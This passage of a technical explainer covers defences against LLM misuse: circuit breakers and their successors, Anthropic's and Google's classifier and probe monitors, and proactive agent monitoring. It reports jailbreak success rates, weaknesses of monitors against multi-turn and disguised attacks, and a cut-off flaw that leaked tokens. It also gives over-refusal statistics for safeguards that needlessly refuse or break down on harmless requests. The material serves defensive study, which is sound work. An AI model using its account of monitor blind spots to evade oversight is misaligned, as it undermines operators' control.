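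Zou and colleagues trained two models, one of which, Llama-3-8B, already refused most harmful requests. Text that begins with such a request may therefore produce the activations of a refusal instead of those of a harmful answer. To avoid this, they deleted the requests from some examples and kept only the harmful answers, which lowered the average attack success rate from 5.8% to 2.5% in a test with six kinds of attack. They also added refusals to the retain set to preserve the model's ability to refuse.

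The rerouting loss applies to the circuit breaker set. If h is the frozen copy's activation vector for a piece of text and h′ is the trained copy's vector for the same text, then

rerouting loss = max(0, cos(h, h′)), where cos(h, h′) = h·h′ ÷ (‖h‖ ‖h′‖)

The cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For example, h = (3, 4) has a similarity of 0.96 with h′ = (4, 3) and 0 with h′ = (−4, 3). The copies start out identical, so the similarity starts at 1, and training pushes it towards 0. Because of the cut-off at zero, pushing the similarity below 0 does not reduce the loss any further.

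The retain loss, computed on the retain set, is the distance between the two vectors, ‖h − h′‖. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is about 1.41. Unlike cosine similarity, it also penalises a change in a vector's length.

The total loss at step t of T is

L = α(1 − t/2T) × rerouting loss + α(t/2T) × retain loss

For Llama-3, α was 10 and training took 150 steps. The weight on rerouting therefore fell from about 10 to 7.5 halfway through and 5 at the end, while the weight on retention rose from about 0 to 2.5 and 5. Training mainly disrupts harmful outputs at first, then gradually puts more weight on preserving everything else.

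Zou and colleagues applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20. They used LoRA, a method that trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Training took 20 minutes on one graphics processor, and the finished model needs no extra computation for each answer.

### Why the wording of the request matters less

A thief could ask the accounts assistant for a forged invoice in more ways than any developer could list, but every successful request ends with the model writing a forged invoice. Zou and colleagues argue that the activations that produce such an output don't depend on the attack used, so a developer only needs to cover the kinds of output that the model should never produce. The model also writes one token at a time, so an attack has to keep the breaker from tripping throughout the answer.

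This argument about where the defence acts doesn't prove that wording has no effect. The rerouting loss covers the user's text as well as the answer, so a harmful request can itself trip the breaker. In some of Zou and colleagues' examples, the activations changed sharply before the model had written anything, while in another they changed only after it had begun to write.

In that second case, the user sees the start of an answer and then nonsense. The accounts assistant might write the heading of the forged invoice and then repeat meaningless fragments. The rerouting loss moves the activations away from their old direction without specifying a new one, which probably explains why the output is often gibberish instead of a refusal. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, consider this a serious drawback in applications that need a clear, prompt refusal. An employee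 whose harmless question trips the breaker would not know whether the assistant had refused or broken down. Zou and colleagues suggest adding a probe that detects when the breaker trips, stops the output and displays an explanation.

### The results reported in 2024

Zou and colleagues tested each model in ten settings, one with plain harmful requests and nine that each used a different attack. MT-Bench scores how well a model follows instructions, with a maximum of 10. The refusal rate comes from 500 non-toxic requests in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

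| | Mistral-7B, original | Mistral-7B, circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B, original | Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attack success, ten settings | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |
| Success of plain harmful requests | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Highest attack success in any setting | 95.0% | 23.3% | 91.2% | 9.6% |
| MT-Bench | 7.60 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |
| Refusals on WildChat | 2.0% | 3.4% | 2.2% | 6.2% |

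Average attack success fell by 87% on Mistral and 90% on Llama-3, with almost no change in MT-Bench scores. For comparison, a version of Mistral trained against one attack had an average attack success rate of 31.7%, an MT-Bench score of 6.00 and a WildChat refusal rate of 10.6%. Later evaluations found that the original robustness claims were too strong.

On WildChat, circuit breakers raised Llama-3's needless refusals from 11 to 31 in 500 requests. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often people attack the system. Suppose one request in 1,000 is an attack like those in the tests. Circuit breakers on Llama-3 would then prevent about 0.34 harmful answers per 1,000 requests and add about 40 refusals, so they are worthwhile only if a harmful answer is at least 117 times as bad as a needless refusal. The ratio for Mistral is about 21, because circuit breakers prevented more harmful answers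 and added fewer needless refusals there.

Zou and colleagues also trained circuit breakers for agents, using examples of harmful calls to software tools. They then tested Llama-3 with and without circuit breakers on 100 requests for harmful actions, such as sending a fraudulent email about a lottery prize. The original model complied with 58 requests, and the model with circuit breakers complied with 8. A prompt telling the original model to avoid harm reduced compliance only to 29. When the researchers forced the model to start its reply with a tool call, the original complied with 82 requests, the prompted model with 78 and the model with circuit breakers with 14. With circuit breakers, the model's score on a standard test of ordinary tool use rose slightly, from 74.8 to 76.0.

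The requests in the agent test were openly harmful. In the case of the €18,000 transfer to a fraudster's account, the employee's request is legitimate and the tool call looks like any other payment, so the test is no evidence that a circuit breaker would stop it.

The breaker's coverage also depends on its training examples. Zou and colleagues divided these into six categories of harm, trained a separate Llama-3 on each and tested every version on all six. Each version did well on its own category but less well on categories unlike it. Training on a broad category such as illegal activities gave wider protection than training on a narrow one such as cybercrime. The choice of category mattered less for Mistral. A developer protecting the accounts assistant should therefore include forged invoices and false tax claims in the circuit breaker set, instead of assuming examples of cybercrime will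 cover them.

### Rerouting compared with a probe that halts the answer

An activation probe can be trained on the same harmful and harmless examples without changing the model. Zou and colleagues trained probes to distinguish the two sets using the activations at each token of an answer. If the probe flagged any token, the system stopped the answer and replaced it with a refusal. They tried a linear probe and a small neural network, and set each threshold so that over-refusal on WildChat roughly matched that of the model with circuit breakers.

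The table gives average attack success over five of the ten settings, so the figures for circuit breakers differ slightly from those above.

| | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80.6% | 32.6% |
| Linear probe | 19.0% | 9.0% |
| Neural-network probe | 14.3% | 6.8% |
| Circuit breakers | 11.2% | 3.1% |

Circuit breakers had the lower average attack success rate on both models, although the neural-network probe did better in two of the five settings on Mistral. The comparison favours the probes, because the attackers did not know about them and did not try to evade them. However, a probe gives the user a clear refusal, and an operator can adjust its threshold without retraining the model. Most of the reduction in attack success came from monitoring the activations throughout the answer, which a probe can also do. A developer could use both, so that the probe stops answers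 the breaker misses.

### Why measurements of over-refusal disagree

Later comparisons found much more over-refusal than the WildChat test did. *X-Boundary* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) retrained circuit breakers to resist attacks spread over several turns of conversation, then counted refusals on four sets of harmless prompts. Many of these prompts sound dangerous, such as a question about the harmful effects of a drug. The table also includes the paper's modified version of the method, also called X-Boundary.

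| | XSTest | OKTest | OR-Bench | PHTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3-8B** | | | | |
| Original | 7% | 9% | 8% | 14% |
| Circuit breakers | 24% | 28% | 36% | 52% |
| X-Boundary | 8% | 14% | 8% | 29% |
| **Mistral-7B** | | | | |
| Original | 10% | 21% | 4% | 13% |
| Circuit breakers | 45% | 32% | 55% | 50% |
| X-Boundary | 19% | 23% | 10% | 26% |

The choice of prompts explains part of the gap. WildChat contains mostly everyday requests, while these four sets concentrate on prompts that a model is most likely to mistake for harmful ones. Lu and colleagues found that these borderline prompts produce activations that overlap with those of harmful prompts, so a defence that disrupts the harmful activations also disrupts some of the harmless ones. Their circuit breakers also had different training data from the originals, so the higher figures don't show that the 2024 measurements were wrong.

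A test that looks only for refusals treats gibberish as an answer, so a broken model can appear more helpful than a working one. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) retrained circuit breakers on Llama-3 and Mistral and tested them on 1,320 harmless prompts from the hard part of OR-Bench. On Llama-3, counted refusals fell by 48.6 percentage points compared with the original model, but 77.1% of the replies were gibberish. On Mistral, counted refusals fell by 2.4 points and 22.1% of the replies were gibberish. MT-Bench didn't reveal the problem either, as scores fell by only 0.18 on Llama-3 and 0.01 on Mistral.

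Zou and colleagues avoided this mistake on WildChat by checking for improbable text as well as the usual refusal words, so missed gibberish is unlikely to explain their low figures. Wertheizer and colleagues measured their 77.1% on one retrained version with difficult prompts, so it is not an estimate for the original model in everyday use.

Even results from benchmarks with the same name can be hard to compare. Lu and colleagues found that the original Llama-3 refused 8% of their OR-Bench prompts. In the test by Wertheizer and colleagues, the refusal rate fell by 48.6 percentage points, so the original model must have refused at least 48.6% of prompts. XSTest has another weakness as a test of circuit breakers. Zou and colleagues put it in the retain set, so a model trained on their data has already seen the questions. XSTest refusals changed by less than one percentage point in the models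 that Wertheizer and colleagues retrained, even though those models produced a lot of gibberish on OR-Bench.

The right benchmark for an operator is the one that resembles its users' requests. Suppose 20 of the accounts assistant's 1,000 requests sound suspicious but are harmless, such as a question about how invoice fraud works. If circuit breakers raised over-refusal by 4 percentage points on ordinary requests, as on WildChat, and by 28 on suspicious ones, as in the OR-Bench test by Lu and colleagues, the assistant would refuse about 39 more ordinary requests and 6 more suspicious ones. For a team of fraud investigators whose 1,000 requests are half ordinary and half suspicious but harmless, the figures would be 20 and 140, and the team would probably find the model unusable.

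### What later methods changed

Several successors try to separate borderline harmless cases from harmful ones. X-Boundary adds a third loss that pushes the activations for refusals of harmful requests towards right angles with those for harmless answers to borderline questions. Compared with ordinary circuit breakers, this cut over-refusal on Llama-3 by an average of 20 points across the four tests, while attack success was almost the same. On Mistral, it cut over-refusal by about 26 points but raised attack success by 1 to 2 points in each of three tests. Much of the over-refusal therefore comes from how the original method is trained and isn't necessary for robustness.

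Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, point out two things that the original losses leave out. Nothing pushes harmless activations away from harmful ones, and nothing draws the new harmful activations together. Their replacement for the rerouting loss does both of its jobs with a comparison of distances:

loss = max(0, d(h′, p) − d(h′, h) + m)

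Here h and h′ are the old and new activations for a harmful example, p is the average of the new harmful activations, d is a distance and m is a margin. If h′ is 0.4 from p and 0.6 from h, and m is 0.5, the loss is 0.3. It is zero only when h′ is closer to p than to h by at least 0.5. A similar loss keeps harmless activations near their original positions and away from p. Simko and colleagues also train a small network that makes the harmful examples harder to recognise. They report that attack success on Llama-3 fell from 29% to 5% in one group of tests and from 14% to 0% in another.

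Other successors try to replace the gibberish with a refusal. *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes RepBend, which moves harmful activations as far as possible from their original positions and makes them similar to one another, so that the model refuses consistently. Another term in the loss keeps the model's output probabilities on harmless text close to the original ones. But distance, unlike cosine similarity, has no maximum, and Simko and colleagues warn that training can push the activations away from their original positions indefinitely unless the developer stops it at the right time.

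Xie and colleagues train a model so that its refusals are harder to remove. They find the direction in the activations most strongly linked to refusing by comparing the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts. During training they randomly delete this direction at some layers and tokens, and still require the model to refuse. The model therefore has to learn to return to refusing from a state in which it would normally comply. They report that this lowers attack success by about 95% across four families of models.

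There may be a limit to what any of these methods can remove. In *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that a developer can't completely erase harmful concepts from activations without also damaging harmless abilities. Their theorem is too strong as stated, because it implies that the least damaging way to erase every trace of harm is to replace all activations with a constant. If part of the activations has nothing to do with harm, a developer could keep that part and do less damage. The overlap that Lu and colleagues found is better evidence that harmful concepts and harmless abilities are hard to separate in practice. Instead of erasing concepts, Yang, Chen and colleagues train models to write down any unsafe concepts in a request before deciding how to respond, which is meant to make harmful and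 harmless cases easier to separate.

AnchorRep, Wertheizer and colleagues' method, compares the model with a different, frozen model called the anchor. Training makes the two models organise harmful prompts differently, so that prompts with similar activations in one need not have similar activations in the other. Further losses steer the model towards refusal and preserve its behaviour on harmless prompts. The training set contains only 30 harmful prompts. The next table compares AnchorRep with three earlier methods on the OR-Bench prompts and MT-Bench. Attack success was at most 5% for all four methods.

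| | Gibberish replies | Change in refusals (points) | Change in MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3-8B** | | | |
| Circuit breakers | 77.1% | −48.6 | −0.18 |
| RepBend | 0.1% | +9.2 | −0.19 |
| Simko and colleagues' method | 28.4% | −1.1 | −0.06 |
| AnchorRep | 0% | −7.7 | +0.11 |
| **Mistral-7B** | | | |
| Circuit breakers | 22.1% | −2.4 | −0.01 |
| RepBend | 10.0% | +9.9 | −0.07 |
| Simko and colleagues' method | 33.6% | +17.6 | −2.36 |
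| AnchorRep | 0% | +4.1 | −0.05 |

The results for Simko and colleagues' method conflict with their claim that it does not reduce standard performance. Retraining may explain some of the difference, since these methods are sensitive to their settings. Wertheizer and colleagues chose AnchorRep's settings separately for each model, and with other settings AnchorRep also damaged harmless replies. Developers should therefore test a method on their own models before relying on a published ranking.

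In response to some harmful requests, a model trained with AnchorRep writes a fluent answer with no usable content, such as a description of an invented device. Wertheizer and colleagues call this hollow compliance. It stops the harm without producing gibberish. However, if a harmless request triggered it, the user would have less warning that the answer was worthless than if the model had refused or written gibberish.

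A developer can also combine circuit breakers with a defence outside the model. *D-Judge* (2026) tests a program that rewords each reply, keeping its meaning, before the user sees it. Against five multi-turn attacks, Llama-3 had an average attack success rate of 17.0% with circuit breakers alone, 10.7% with rewording alone and 3.0% with both.

### Who uses circuit breakers

Gray Swan AI, where several of the original researchers worked, has built circuit breakers into Cygnet, a version of Llama-3-8B that also uses other ways of controlling activations. In the 2024 tests, Cygnet's average attack success rate was 0.8% and its MT-Bench score was 8.21, compared with 8.05 for the original model. These figures don't show how much of the improvement came from circuit breakers. Cygnet is also just one 8-billion-parameter model from the method's inventors, so it isn't evidence that the companies behind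 the largest assistants use the technique.

The successors have mostly been tested on open models of similar size, because retraining a model requires access to its weights. The accounts firm could add a circuit breaker to an open model it runs itself. If it buys access to a model through an API, only the provider can add one, and the firm would have to rely on defences outside the model, such as classifiers that screen requests and replies.

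## Screening conversations with classifiers and activation probes

A firm that can't retrain its model can still add a runtime monitor that allows or blocks the reply to each request. Anthropic and Google have both published designs and test results for monitors on their assistants, Claude and Gemini.

### What the monitor reads and when it acts

Suppose again that a thief asks the accounts assistant for a forged invoice. An input classifier reads the request and can block it before the model writes anything. An output classifier reads the reply while the model writes it, so it can catch a forged invoice even if the request looked harmless. An exchange classifier reads both together, which helps when a reply looks harmful only alongside the request. All three are usually language models, often smaller than the one they guard.

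Activation probes, such as the halting probe that Zou and colleagues compared with rerouting, do not require a second model, but only someone who runs the guarded model can attach them.

After each token, an output classifier estimates from the text so far how likely the complete reply is to be harmful. Most assistants display a reply as they write it, so a classifier that waited for the end would have to delay the whole reply or act too late. Once the estimate passes a threshold, the program stops sending text, but the user keeps whatever has already appeared.

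Frequent scoring creates many chances for a false alarm. If each token of a harmless 600-token reply had an independent 0.01% chance of triggering a stop, the monitor would cut off about 6% of such replies. Some designs therefore average the score over neighbouring tokens.

### Anthropic's classifiers of 2025

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, combined an input classifier with an output classifier to protect Claude against jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get past a model's refusal training. They were most concerned with universal jailbreaks, which work on the great majority of questions in a field. A jailbreak that works only once is of limited use to a novice trying to build a weapon, who needs detailed answers to many questions and can't tell which are wrong.

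Training starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of forbidden and permitted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the permitted list includes school chemistry and the uses of common medicines. A language model without safety training writes requests and replies for every category. The developers then create more examples by translating these, rewording them and applying known jailbreaks. Adding the permitted list improved robustness by over 40%, probably because the classifiers could then separate harmful from harmless cases better at the same false-alarm limit.

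Each training reply has a single label, harmful or harmless, for the whole text. Early in training, the output classifier's score at every token is compared with that label. Later, the comparison shifts to the highest score so far. This matches how the classifier is used, where one high score ends the reply and a low score afterwards can't restart it.

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions, and the best-known results come from different ones.

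| | Prototype | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Attackers | About 183 active participants | Automated jailbreak attempts |
| Result | No report answered all ten target questions | Attack success fell from 86% to under 5% |
| Harmless traffic | Refused about 44% of all traffic | Refused 0.38 percentage points more than before |
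| Added computation | Not reported | 23.7% |

A red team, a group that attacks a system to test it, tried to jailbreak the prototype. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours and submitted 113 reports, none of which described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. However, a monitor that refuses 44% of traffic is unusable, and its robustness is little evidence that a more permissive one would be robust.

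The later version is practical, but the evidence for its robustness comes from automated attacks. Its refusal figure is 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of 5,000 real conversations. A working chemist would meet far more refusals than average. In 1,000 chemistry conversations, the classifiers blocked 3.4% on top of the 3.6% that the model itself refused. They also wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 26% of those in GPQA, a graduate-level science test.

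Sharma and colleagues tested whether the output classifier acts in time by cutting each blocked reply at the point where the stream would have stopped. In 117 of 10,000 attempts, the visible part was already harmful. The red-team exercise also exposed a fault in the cut-off. For a while, participants could receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply, and one apparent universal jailbreak depended on this. A firm that installs a monitor should therefore test the mechanism that stops the output as well as the classifier.

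### Why rare attacks call for a second check

Precision fell to about 7% when bad payments were rare, and harmful conversations may be much rarer. If 100 of 1,000,000 conversations are harmful, a monitor with 95% recall and a 0.5% false-alarm rate flags 95 harmful conversations and about 5,000 harmless ones (0.005 × 999,900). Its precision is 95 ÷ 5,095, or under 2%.

A second check can then examine only the flagged conversations. If it has 95% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate, and its errors are independent of the first check's, it keeps 0.95 × 95 ≈ 90 harmful conversations and 0.02 × 5,000 = 100 harmless ones.

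| | Harmful | Harmless | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the first check | 95 | about 5,000 | 1.9% |
| Flagged by both checks | about 90 | about 100 | 47% |

The second check removes 98% of the false alarms but also drops about 5 harmful conversations. Even if it costs 100 times as much per conversation as the first check, it raises the total cost by only about half, because it runs on 5,095 conversations instead of a million.

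Assuming that the two checks are independent is optimistic, as it was for two checkers of the same payment. If the second check wrongly confirmed 20% of the first check's false alarms instead of 2%, 1,000 false alarms would remain and precision would be about 8%.

### Two stages in Anthropic's 2026 system

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, because the earlier pair could miss harm that showed only when request and reply were read together. The exchange classifier used 50% more computation, so they added a smaller model that screens every exchange and passes roughly 10% on to the larger one. The smaller model uses about a third as much computation.

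If the larger model uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, this arrangement uses an average of 1/3 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.43 units. The small model accounts for about 77% of that because it runs on every exchange, even though it uses less compute each time. To reduce compute further, Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the small model with an activation probe. By their estimate, a probe on all layers of a 27-billion-parameter open model takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a 4-billion-parameter classifier.

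The probe computes a score z = w·h + b at each token, where h contains the activations from every layer. A positive z indicates a harmful exchange and a negative z a harmless one. During training, the probe averages z over 16 tokens, which limits the effect of any single token. If fifteen tokens score −4 and one scores 8, the average is −3.25, which still clearly indicates a harmless exchange. In use, the probe keeps a running average instead, which has the same effect but needs less memory.

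The labels also cause a problem because they apply to whole exchanges. Two replies may share a harmless opening paragraph, and then only one becomes harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe's estimated probability of harm for that paragraph towards 50%. The developers therefore weight the penalty at each position in proportion to exp(z̄), where z̄ is the averaged score. A position with a score of −4 counts about 400 times less than one with a score of 2. The probe can then score the shared opening as harmless with almost no penalty, while a confident false alarm is still penalised heavily. On recorded jailbreaks, averaging and weighting together worked better than either alone.

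In the final system, the probe watches every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The system then combines the two scores:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −4, the result is −0.7, because the classifier's score outweighs the probe's mildly suspicious one. Including the probe's score helps because the two make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-team tests, the probe's scores agreed less with the classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other, and the combination missed fewer attacks than either part alone.

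The next table compares the four systems. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Added computation (earlier pair = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per red-team attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 | 0.073% |
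| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is reduced computation. If the earlier pair increased the computation needed to run the model by about 24%, as in the 2025 tests, the final system would increase it by less than 1%.

In a like-for-like comparison, the final system refused about a third less than the earlier pair. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05%, measured over a month in which the system scored real traffic without acting on it, with the 0.38% from 2025, which suggests a larger reduction. But their own version of the earlier pair refused only 0.073%. The two-classifier system refused even less than the final one.

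The red-team results are encouraging but rest on very few successes. At the earlier pair's rate, 198,000 attempts would be expected to produce about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities, but would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The target questions and the guarded models also changed between tests. Despite about 1,700 hours of work, no participant found an attack on the final system that answered all eight questions in sufficient detail. Participants in the two-classifier system's bounty programme also found no such attack on that system, but experts working outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools.

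### Google's probes for requests to Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read only the user's input. These requests are hard to screen for because a programmer who wants to fix a security flaw asks much the same questions as someone who wants to exploit it.

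The main problem was detecting harmful requests in long prompts. A simple linear probe averages its score over the whole prompt, so a short harmful request inside several hundred thousand tokens of ordinary code hardly changes the result. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected takes a weighted average within each window of 10 tokens and uses the highest one. They trained it only on short prompts. Training a probe on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

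The table compares the two probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that received the same prompts with instructions to classify them.

| | Simple linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short, harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
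| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks disguised by another model missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The selected probe solves the length problem and roughly matches the language model on short attacks, but costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. It does much worse on attacks that span several turns or that another model has disguised. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

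These error rates also depend on how the developers weighted each kind of mistake. When choosing the threshold, they counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as 10 times as bad as a missed attack and 25 times as bad as a false alarm on a security question. Under an earlier weighting, which counted a missed attack a fifth as much, the selected probe flagged only 0.2% of ordinary prompts but missed 17% of short attacks and 70% of disguised ones.

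If a million prompts included 100 short attacks and the rest were harmless, the selected probe would flag about 91 attacks and 7,000 harmless prompts at the rates in the table. Its precision would be 1.3%, so it too needs a second stage. Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds. A prompt that scores below the lower one passes, a prompt that scores above the upper one counts as an attack, and Gemini 2.5 Flash decides the cases in between. The combination had a slightly lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error overlap. Unlike Anthropic's system, it lets the probe flag a prompt without a second check if the score is above the upper threshold. Google has since put misuse probes informed by this work into Gemini.

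### Probes for conversations with high stakes

A monitor can also look for conversations that need extra care. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's output, such as medical or investment advice, could have serious consequences. Someone who asks about chest pain has done nothing wrong, so if a probe flags the conversation, checking the answer more carefully would usually make more sense than refusing.

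The probes read one middle layer of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model. They were trained on synthetic conversations written by GPT-4o and tested on six quite different datasets, including medical notes and conversations about mental health. Their average AUROC was above 0.91, comparable to that of medium-sized language models used as monitors, while using about a millionth of the computation.

Despite that AUROC, the probe misses many high-stakes conversations at the thresholds an operator would want. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe found 43% of them, and the best language model found 55%. Half the test conversations were high-stakes, so the probe's precision would be about 98%. If one conversation in 1,000 were high-stakes, its precision would be about 4%.

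The balanced test sets also affect the two-stage design. McKenzie and colleagues rank all conversations by the probe's score, send those nearest the middle of the ranking to a language model and average the two scores. In a balanced set, the middle is the boundary between high-stakes and low-stakes conversations. Where high stakes are rare, conversations in the middle are ordinary and harmless, so this rule would send the wrong ones to the language model. An operator with such traffic would do better to send the highest-scoring conversations or use fixed thresholds, as Google did.

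Some of the probe's mistakes come from single words. It flagged a harmless message about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, but not once the researchers removed "emergency". Adding as few as 32 labelled conversations from the probe's intended setting clearly improved its performance. The accounts firm could label that many in an afternoon, though it would also need to run an open model whose activations it can read.

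### Blocking automatically or sending cases to review

In the base-rate example, a firm that blocked every conversation flagged by the first check would stop about 53 harmless users for each harmful one. If it blocked only conversations flagged by both checks, the ratio would be close to one to one. The second check spares about 4,900 harmless users but lets about 5 more harmful conversations through, so it is worth having unless missing a harmful conversation is at least 1,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless user. It is hard to believe that a forged invoice is that harmful, but an operator might decide that detailed help with a chemical weapon is, and block every conversation the first check flags.

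Real two-stage systems may still block mostly harmless users. At the rates Cunningham and colleagues measured, the first stage sends 55,000 of every million requests to the second, and the system refuses 500. If 100 of the million were harmful and the system caught them all, 400 of the 500 refusals would still be mistakes. Whether that is acceptable depends on what refused users can do next. Rephrasing a question takes a minute, but a chemist cannot use the assistant if the system flags their whole field.

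Human review makes false alarms less harmful to users but takes staff time. If a reviewer needs five minutes per conversation, the first check's 5,095 alarms take about 425 hours, and the 190 that survive both checks take about 16 hours. Review can also come too late. A reviewer who reads the conversation the next day can close the thief's account, but the thief already has the invoice. Holding each flagged reply until someone has read it prevents this but makes harmless users wait. An operator can cut off replies with very high scores at once and send less certain cases to a reviewer.

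The accounts firm works on a much smaller scale. With 1,000 requests a month and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, it would get about five false alarms a month, which one employee can read without a second classifier. But if only one request in 10,000 is harmful, the first real case would arrive after about ten months on average, when that employee had dismissed some 50 false alarms. The €18,000 transfer would probably get past both this monitor and a circuit breaker. Catching it takes a monitor that follows the agent's steps.

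## Warning before an agent reaches an unsafe state

The simplest monitor checks each of an agent's steps against a list of rules and raises an alarm when a step breaks one. This reactive monitoring works well for a rule such as "never pay an account that isn't on the supplier list", because the check can run before the money leaves. It works badly for some other dangers. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule that a car must not hit another vehicle, where an alarm is too late once a collision is unavoidable.

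*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) defines a proactive monitor as a program that takes an agent's history so far and returns the probability that a given bad pattern will appear in the current step or the next k steps.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference between reactive and proactive monitors with a household robot that is boiling water for dinner when its owner asks it to fetch a parcel from the porch. The safety rule is that the robot must not leave the kitchen for more than 10 minutes while the stove is on. Walking to the porch doesn't break this rule, so a reactive monitor does nothing until the time is up, when the pot may already have boiled dry. A proactive monitor could raise the alarm as the robot heads for the door, in time for it to turn off the stove.

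### From recorded runs to a probability of staying safe

To build such a monitor with ProbGuard, someone who knows the setting first writes a few yes-or-no questions. For the stove, the questions are whether it is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the robot has been away for at least 10 minutes. The answers at any moment make up the state, and "yes, no, yes" is unsafe.

The developers then run the agent many times and count how often each state leads to each of the others. In the stove example, 31 of 184 moves from "stove off, robot in kitchen" lead to "stove on, robot in kitchen", a probability of 16.85%. The result is a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them.

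A move that never occurred in the recorded runs may still be possible. ProbGuard therefore adds 1 to the count of every possible move:

P(i → j) = (n_ij + 1) ÷ (n_i + k_i)

Here n_ij is the number of recorded moves from state i to state j, n_i is the number of all recorded moves from i, and k_i is the number of states that can follow i. Suppose a state has two possible successors, one of them unsafe, and none of the 10 recorded moves from that state led to the unsafe one. The estimated probability of the unsafe move is then 1 ÷ 12, or about 8%. Impossible moves, such as a crashed car reaching its destination, keep a probability of zero.

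The chain gives the probability of staying safe from each state. Suppose a robot in the kitchen with the stove on finishes and turns it off with probability 0.8, and walks out with probability 0.2. Once outside, it returns in time with probability 0.7 and stays away too long with probability 0.3. If u and v are the probabilities of eventually breaking the rule from inside and outside the kitchen, then

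u = 0.2v

v = 0.3 + 0.7u

The solution is u ≈ 0.07 and v ≈ 0.35, so the probability of staying safe is 0.93 inside the kitchen and 0.65 outside it. ProbGuard intervenes when this probability falls below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, it would intervene as soon as the robot left the kitchen, but with a threshold of 0.5 it would not intervene until the robot had broken the rule.

In Wang and colleagues' version of the example, the probability is 0.86 and the threshold is 0.9. ProbGuard adds a warning to the text the robot's LLM reads that gives the rule, the current state and the evidence for the prediction. The LLM still chooses the next action, but ProbGuard can also stop the agent. Each check took less than 50 milliseconds in the household tests because ProbGuard can calculate the probabilities for all states in advance.

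### Unsafe outcomes against completed tasks

Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks, using an agent running on GPT-4o-mini. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures on the assumption that the two outcomes never occur together, since they add up to 100% without a monitor.

| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe outcomes | Completed tasks | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
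| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% | 0% |
| Stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% | 22% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% | 38% |
| Stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% | 74% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% | 87% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% | 38% |

ProbGuard removed 94% of the unsafe outcomes when it stopped runs at 0.9, but much of that reduction came from stopping 87% of all runs. Stopping the same share at random would have left about 5.3% of runs unsafe and 7.7% completed. ProbGuard's predictions therefore halved the unsafe outcomes compared with random stopping, which is useful but a much smaller reduction than 94%.

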